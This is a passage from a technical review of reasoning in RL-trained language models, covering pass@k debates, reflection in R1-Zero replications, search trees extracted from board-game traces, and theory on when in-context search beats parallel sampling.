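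The two experiments lengthened chains in different ways, which probably explains much of the conflict. L1's models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at different lengths, while Ghosal and colleagues made models continue when they would have ended their chains. Lengthening a chain seems to help when the model has learned to use the extra length.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tried a third arrangement, in which the model is shown its previous solution and answers again. Independent attempts did better in both mathematics and programming. Gu and colleagues checked three explanations for the gap and found support for one, reduced exploration. With earlier solutions in view, the models thought for much less time and wrote solutions that resembled one another. On one AIME problem,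 Qwen3-14B gave the same faulty argument and the same wrong answer twice running (147 instead of 735). The other two explanations were the lack of a vote and the longer input. Voting among the successive answers didn't close the gap, and putting 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of a question made no difference to accuracy.

So a failed attempt that stays in the model's context is useful, but it also makes a similar attempt more likely. However, Gu and colleagues tested whole answers followed by a new request, and a model may behave differently within a single unfinished chain.

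Longer chains and repeated sampling cannot be ranked in general. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Let Me Think!* that, for some problems about whether points in a network are connected, it takes exponentially many short chains to match one long chain.

### Reflection before and after training

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's checking and backtracking as products of reinforcement learning. Several groups repeated the experiment on smaller base models to see whether the behaviour would appear again.

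In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used PPO, which uses a value model, despite DeepSeek's doubts about value models on long chains. The value model had a limited role under their settings, where the credit for each token is the final reward minus the value model's estimate at that point. If it estimates a 30% chance that a partial chain will lead to the right answer, and the chain does, the next token gets +0.7. A poor estimate makes learning noisier but doesn't change which answers earn reward. The 32-billion-parameter model beat the one DeepSeek had trained from the same base, in a tenth of the training steps.

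Hu and colleagues looked for reflection by counting answers that contained "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however". Reward and answer length both began to rise faster around step 680, and the team found more pronounced reflection when they read the outputs. Correct answers containing these words were also longer than average, which they took as a sign that reflection uses extra thinking time. But a longer text is more likely to contain any given word, so the comparison is weak evidence.

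Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, have the more informative design, because they gave ten base models from different families the same simple training and tracked their behaviour from the start. They considered keywords too crude and had GPT-4o label each response for backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases, a scheme they took from Gandhi and colleagues. The results depended heavily on the base model:

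- Qwen2.5-7B and 32B checked and backtracked from the outset, and training barely changed how often. Accuracy rose all the same.
- In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking went from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%.
- Mistral-7B's answers grew longer too, but they turned into incoherent text in mixed languages, with no growth in any of the four behaviours.

Most early replications used Qwen2.5, which makes them poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates reflection. Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen's head start to the large amount of synthetic text in its pretraining. The best evidence that reinforcement learning does create reflection comes from Mistral-24B, where reflection went from rare to common with only about 8,000 problems and a reward for correct answers. But the starting rate was "nearly 0%", not zero, so the training may have had a few examples to reinforce. The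 labels also describe only what a response looks like, not whether a check caught an error or a failed attempt influenced the next one.

### The pass@k dispute

If training only reinforces what a model already samples, perhaps it adds no new solutions at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the model before training many more attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

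pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. On an ordinary benchmark, the model would appear unable to solve the problem, even though it can with repeated sampling.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with RLVR, most of them released by Zeng and colleagues. They used six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to AIME, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images. The RLVR-trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of harder mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

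To see how this can happen, suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model averages 99%, but the trained model averages only 50% because it still never solves the second problem.

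Yue and colleagues have further evidence that the base model could already produce the solutions before training. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't solve in enough attempts. For two AIME problems, they also measured how probable the trained model's chains were under the base model, and the results suggested that the base model already tended to write such chains. Some of the base model's correct chains on the hardest questions were also long and reflective. Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve, presumably because the examples contained methods the smaller model didn't have.

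The base model could be solving some problems by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time in 256 tries and about 64% of the time in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for problems the base model rarely solved. On the school arithmetic set, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. On AIME it was 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, which is reassuring but a very small sample. The curves also crossed on the programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

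Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral-24B. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model for every k they tried, up to 128. This is also the model that went from almost no reflection to a great deal, and Yue and colleagues don't list it among those they tested. Perhaps training adds most when the base model rarely reflects. That is a guess based on one model and two benchmarks, and the curves might still cross at a larger k.

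The coverage result from Yue and colleagues, if correct, is compatible with in-context search. A chain that tries several options and rejects the bad ones does in one attempt what a base model might need dozens of attempts to do, so the base model should catch up as k grows. The gain in single-attempt accuracy also matters in practice, because someone who doesn't know the answer usually can't pick out the one correct attempt in 256. The result does challenge the idea that this training discovers methods the base model could never have produced, as AlphaZero discovered new ways to play Go. The training runs were small compared with DeepSeek's, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result.

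Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept much of this diagnosis and look for a way to learn from the problems that GRPO can't use, where every sampled answer is wrong. Their method has three stages:

1. Sample up to 256 answers per problem to find those the model solves very rarely or not at all.
2. Pick 20 problems near that boundary, have a teacher write worked solutions, and fine-tune the model on them.
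3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds of the curriculum, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher on average than at the start, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average. The results varied widely, though. Plain RLVR raised Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 33.3% for the curriculum, so it can sometimes increase coverage.

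The curriculum gets its new solutions from a teacher, though, so it fits the view of Yue and colleagues that imitation can widen a model's range, and is only weak evidence that trial and error can do so unaided. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, which would have separated the two effects. Some of the starting scores are oddly low. A model distilled from a later version of R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 questions at the first attempt, possibly because a length limit cut off its chains. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish in time, as in the experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues, and not from any new way of solving the problems.

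## Search trees in reasoning traces, and when in-context search pays

Accuracy scores, including pass@k, don't show how a model used its chain of thought to reach an answer. To find out, researchers have to reconstruct the options in the chain and test whether they affect the result. This is hard in mathematical arguments, where it is often unclear where one option ends and the next begins. Board games make it easier because each option is a move on a known square.

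### Lookahead in four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play each other at four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four of their pieces in a row wins. The game is probably rarer online than chess, so a model has less to recall. Of the 27 entrants, 14 (counting one model twice, at two effort settings) had full reasoning traces that outsiders could read, 9,696 traces in total.

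Another language model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a tree. If a trace covers moves A and B, and two possible replies to A, the tree has two branches and the first one splits again. Breadth is the number of candidate first moves in the trace, and depth is the number of moves ahead it goes, counting both players' moves. A person also converted 140 of the traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of these traces and were identical in 75%, and most of the mismatches were small.

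The trees were shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 moves across models, compared with 4 to 6 for human players in earlier research. The human figure is an estimate from a cognitive model fitted to people's moves, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more at its high effort setting than at its medium one. Both settings use the same weights, so the extra thinking must have helped. When Chen and colleagues used breadth and depth together to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth was not (−0.015, p = 0.82). But with only 14 data points, and with broad trees also tending to be deep, the regression could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

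Their stronger evidence comes from predicting individual moves. They compared two ways of scoring the moves in a tree:

- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the option that is best for them.
- The myopic model scores only the position right after the candidate move and ignores everything deeper.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but a reply in the trace reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the best reply reduces it to 1. The full-tree model predicts B and the myopic model predicts A. The myopic model fitted the choices better for all 13 entrants with enough data. On 1,236 turns only the myopic model was right, and on 512 only the full-tree model was. Earlier research on human players had found the reverse.

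Chen and colleagues also fitted a model with an adjustable weight on deeper positions, and the best weight was close to zero for every entrant. With a broader set of scoring features, the best weight was zero for ten entrants and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three models may make some use of what they find deeper in the tree.

Finally, they deleted paragraphs from three models' finished traces and had each model choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the decision, so the model couldn't just copy it.

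| Also removed from the trace | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0–2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| Text about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% |

The models' choice clearly depends on the trace, but almost all of that effect comes from a few shallow paragraphs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

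The result of the deletion test has another possible explanation. A chain might contain an analysis of several replies, followed by a summary saying that the move looks strong. Because the summary mentions only the first move, it would stay in the trace with the shallow paragraphs and preserve the result of the deeper analysis. The prediction results are evidence against this explanation, because lookahead that shaped the summaries should have helped the full-tree model. That argument assumes that the language models evaluate positions roughly as the scoring function does.

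A trace can look like a search even when its deep part has little effect, because writing a plausible sequence of moves is a different task from using it. To use it, a model has to compare the ends of several branches scattered through a long text and carry the results back to the first move. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier text, may do this badly. Models may also have learned to look for immediate threats instead, or they may ignore distant positions because they often predict them wrongly, in which case ignoring them is sensible. GRPO does little to remove unused lookahead because it rewards every token of a successful answer.

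The results for rejected moves are harder to interpret. Deleting the analysis of a rejected move rarely changed the model's choice, but the favourable analysis of the chosen move remained, so we would expect the choice to stay the same. In mathematics, a failed attempt can provide information that the next attempt needs, and this experiment doesn't test for that.

It also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in size, data and training, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning.

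### Chess before and after reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did make that comparison, with small chess models that they trained from scratch. The models read and write only chess moves, with no ordinary language. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the next move in human games.
2. It learned by imitation to write out a search tree before answering. For each puzzle, another small model proposed first moves and played out several continuations of each. A program merged these into a tree and wrote it out one branch at a time, and a strong chess program, Stockfish, picked the best continuation as the answer.
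3. It solved puzzles under GRPO, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

The second stage matters for interpreting the results because fine-tuning had already taught the models to lay out alternatives, return to an earlier position and commit to one line. The experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning creates search, but it does show how reinforcement learning changes search that the models could already write out.

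Shen and colleagues examined the trees in two training runs, on models with 20 and 50 million parameters. Reinforcement learning made the trees wider but left their maximum depth roughly unchanged. Both the model's own moves and the replies it expected got better. The models also became more likely to mention the correct move and to choose the best move they had considered, so their search improved both in proposing options and in judging them.

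Long solutions remained a weakness. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the larger model's traces contained a full solution line four moves deep. Fine-tuning may be partly responsible. The lines in its example trees averaged about five moves, a length Shen and colleagues hadn't tuned, and deeper examples might have led the model to produce deeper trees.

They also estimated how likely the 50-million-parameter model was to play each legal move, averaging over 128 traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured.

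In one hard puzzle, after the first stage of training, the model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right one was still unlikely. Reinforcement learning then made it the top choice within 750 steps, although a different wrong move stayed likely.

This is relevant to the pass@k dispute because it shows how training can find rare solutions without raising pass@k. In the larger chess models, pass@1 rose while pass@16 barely changed. Shen and colleagues attribute this to hard puzzles, where training strengthens both rare correct moves and wrong ones, and the two effects work against each other.

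One of their side experiments suggests that lookahead can affect the answer. They replaced the opponent's replies in a fine-tuned model's trace with those from the real solution, then let the model continue. It solved more puzzles on the first attempt. However, the real replies may also reveal part of the solution, and the experiment tested models before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict the four-in-a-row result.

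The chess models are tiny, and each puzzle has one accepted solution. Still, both studies found broad, shallow trees, and the chess study found that reinforcement learning improved breadth and judgement more than depth.

### The value of finding the first mistake

Even a shallow search can be worthwhile if each failure rules out enough wrong answers. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out mathematically when a chain that keeps its failed attempts should beat parallel sampling. Their account has three parts:

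- The base model supplies a prior, meaning the initial probability of each possible next step.
- After a failed attempt, the model reflects and names one step as faulty.
- On later attempts, that step becomes less likely at the same point in the solution.

The third part follows a simple rule. A language model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities, and here

new score = original score − η × (number of times reflection has named the step)

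Each time reflection names a step, its odds against the alternatives fall by a factor of e^η. With η at 0.7, they roughly halve.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps, the model has two equally likely options at each step, and only one sequence is right. An independent attempt succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so parallel sampling needs about a million attempts on average. If every failure instead reveals the earliest wrong step and rules out the option chosen there, each failure settles one step. The model then needs at most 21 attempts, and 11 on average, because it guesses about half of the steps correctly the first time.

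The saving is so large because a wrong early step makes every solution that begins with it wrong. Ruling out a wrong first step therefore eliminates half of all possible solutions, compared with one in a million for ruling out a single complete wrong answer.

The general theorem drops the assumption of perfect reflection. Let n be the number of steps, W the largest number of options at any step, and γ the least probability that the base model gives to a correct next step. Reflection finds the earliest error with probability at least p, once that error has occurred in m failed attempts. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is at most about

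nWm + (nW / pη) × log(1/γ) + (1/p²) × log(1/δ)

This grows in proportion to the length of the problem, while the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially. This also depends only logarithmically on γ, so the correct step can be quite unlikely at first. But its probability can't be zero, so the theorem is consistent with the view that the base model limits what later search can reach.

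If reflection finds errors late, the advantage disappears. In the 20-step example, suppose reflection identifies only errors in the second half until it has eliminated all of them. For the first thousand or so attempts, the chance of getting the first step right stays at 50%. The model keeps learning that particular endings fail, but there are too many endings for this to help. Short delays do less harm: with two options per step, if reflection can identify a step up to three places after the real error, the bound on attempts grows by a factor of about 15.

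Wolf and colleagues also show that encouraging steps is riskier than criticizing them. If reflection makes a bad step more likely, the chance of success falls.

Their model assumes that an attempt becomes less likely after the chain rejects it, but real models often violate this assumption. Gu and colleagues found that models shown their earlier solutions tended to repeat them. They note that such models should in theory be able to do more than models working independently. The extra information helps only if the model uses it to avoid repeating mistakes.

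Wolf and colleagues looked for this failure by counting how many chains that ended in wrong answers on AIME 2025 had resumed from an already rejected line of reasoning. All three models were distilled from R1.

| Model size | Always taking the likeliest token | Ordinary random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Larger models looped less, but over a quarter of the largest model's failed chains still looped with random sampling. The theorem assumes there are no such loops, so it describes the best case for in-context search.

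### What the theory implies for RLVR

DeepSeek's chains grew longer during training, and Wolf and colleagues treat this growth as a series of stages, each of which adds one more attempt. They ask what the best next attempt would be, given the earlier attempts and some imperfect reflections on them. Their answer is the same rule as before, with a specific value for η:

η = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that a step flagged as wrong by reflection is actually wrong. If p is 0.8, each flag cuts the odds that the step is correct to a quarter of their previous value. This is Bayesian updating, and it gives a reason why training that rewards correct answers might favour in-context search.

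This is far from a proof that RLVR produces such search, and Wolf and colleagues say that they don't model the real training process. They assume that reflection already works better than chance, that its errors are independent, and that criticising one step gives no information about the others. They also use a different training objective, the average log probability of the correct solution, which rewards spreading probability across several plausible solutions. RLVR rewards a correct final answer, so the best policy for a single attempt is to commit to the most likely solution.

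They tested the first of these assumptions by inserting one error into a chain of arithmetic or a worked equation and asking a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find it. The model named the exact step in a fair share of cases and a later step in others. These errors are much easier to check than a bad idea in a competition problem, so the test shows only that some models can locate errors in simple material.

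Wolf and colleagues cut chains from the two smaller distilled models on AIME 2025 problems at intervals of about 1,000 tokens. From each cut, they sampled several continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer. This share generally climbed towards 100% in successful chains, with some setbacks, but stayed low and fluctuated in unsuccessful ones.

A rising curve is weak evidence for search, because any chain that ends in the right answer will probably have a high success rate near its end, even if it is one long derivation with no alternatives. The changes in success rate at points where the model corrected itself are more informative. Most were small, some lowered the chance of success, and a few raised it a lot. That fits a process in which an occasional correction rules out a major mistake. However, Wolf and colleagues measured these changes only in chains that eventually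 succeeded, which makes large gains more likely to appear.

### Learning to backtrack

The chess models learned to write search trees by imitation. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) show in *Search, Fail, Recover* that imitation can also teach a model when to give up on a branch. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to navigate a network while seeing only the next possible moves. Adding examples of failed branches, each with the point to return to, raised its success rate by 72.7 percentage points over training on correct routes alone. When the model chose to go back, a program removed the failed branch from its context, so the search was partly explicit.

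Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn tree search without examples. The model searches a hidden tree with a goal at the end of one branch. At each step, the model's input is its current position and whether that position is a dead end, and it can move down a branch or back up. It gets a reward only at the goal, and the attempt ends if it repeats a move from the same position.

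The model learns in two stages to do depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. On trees one level deep, it learns to leave dead ends and avoid repeating itself, but it fails on deeper trees because it doesn't back up again once it has tried every branch below a point. Training on trees two levels deep teaches it to back up again, and it then succeeds with high probability on much deeper trees, up to a limit set in advance. One part of the network tracks the moves it has tried, and another detects failure and makes the model back up.

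This is the clearest case of reinforcement learning creating search from nothing, since all the network's trainable weights start at zero. But the network is heavily simplified, with two attention heads, and Yang and colleagues freeze most of its weights for the second stage. The environment also signals when the model has reached a dead end. A model working on a mathematics problem usually has to recognize a dead end itself and then work out which earlier step led to it.
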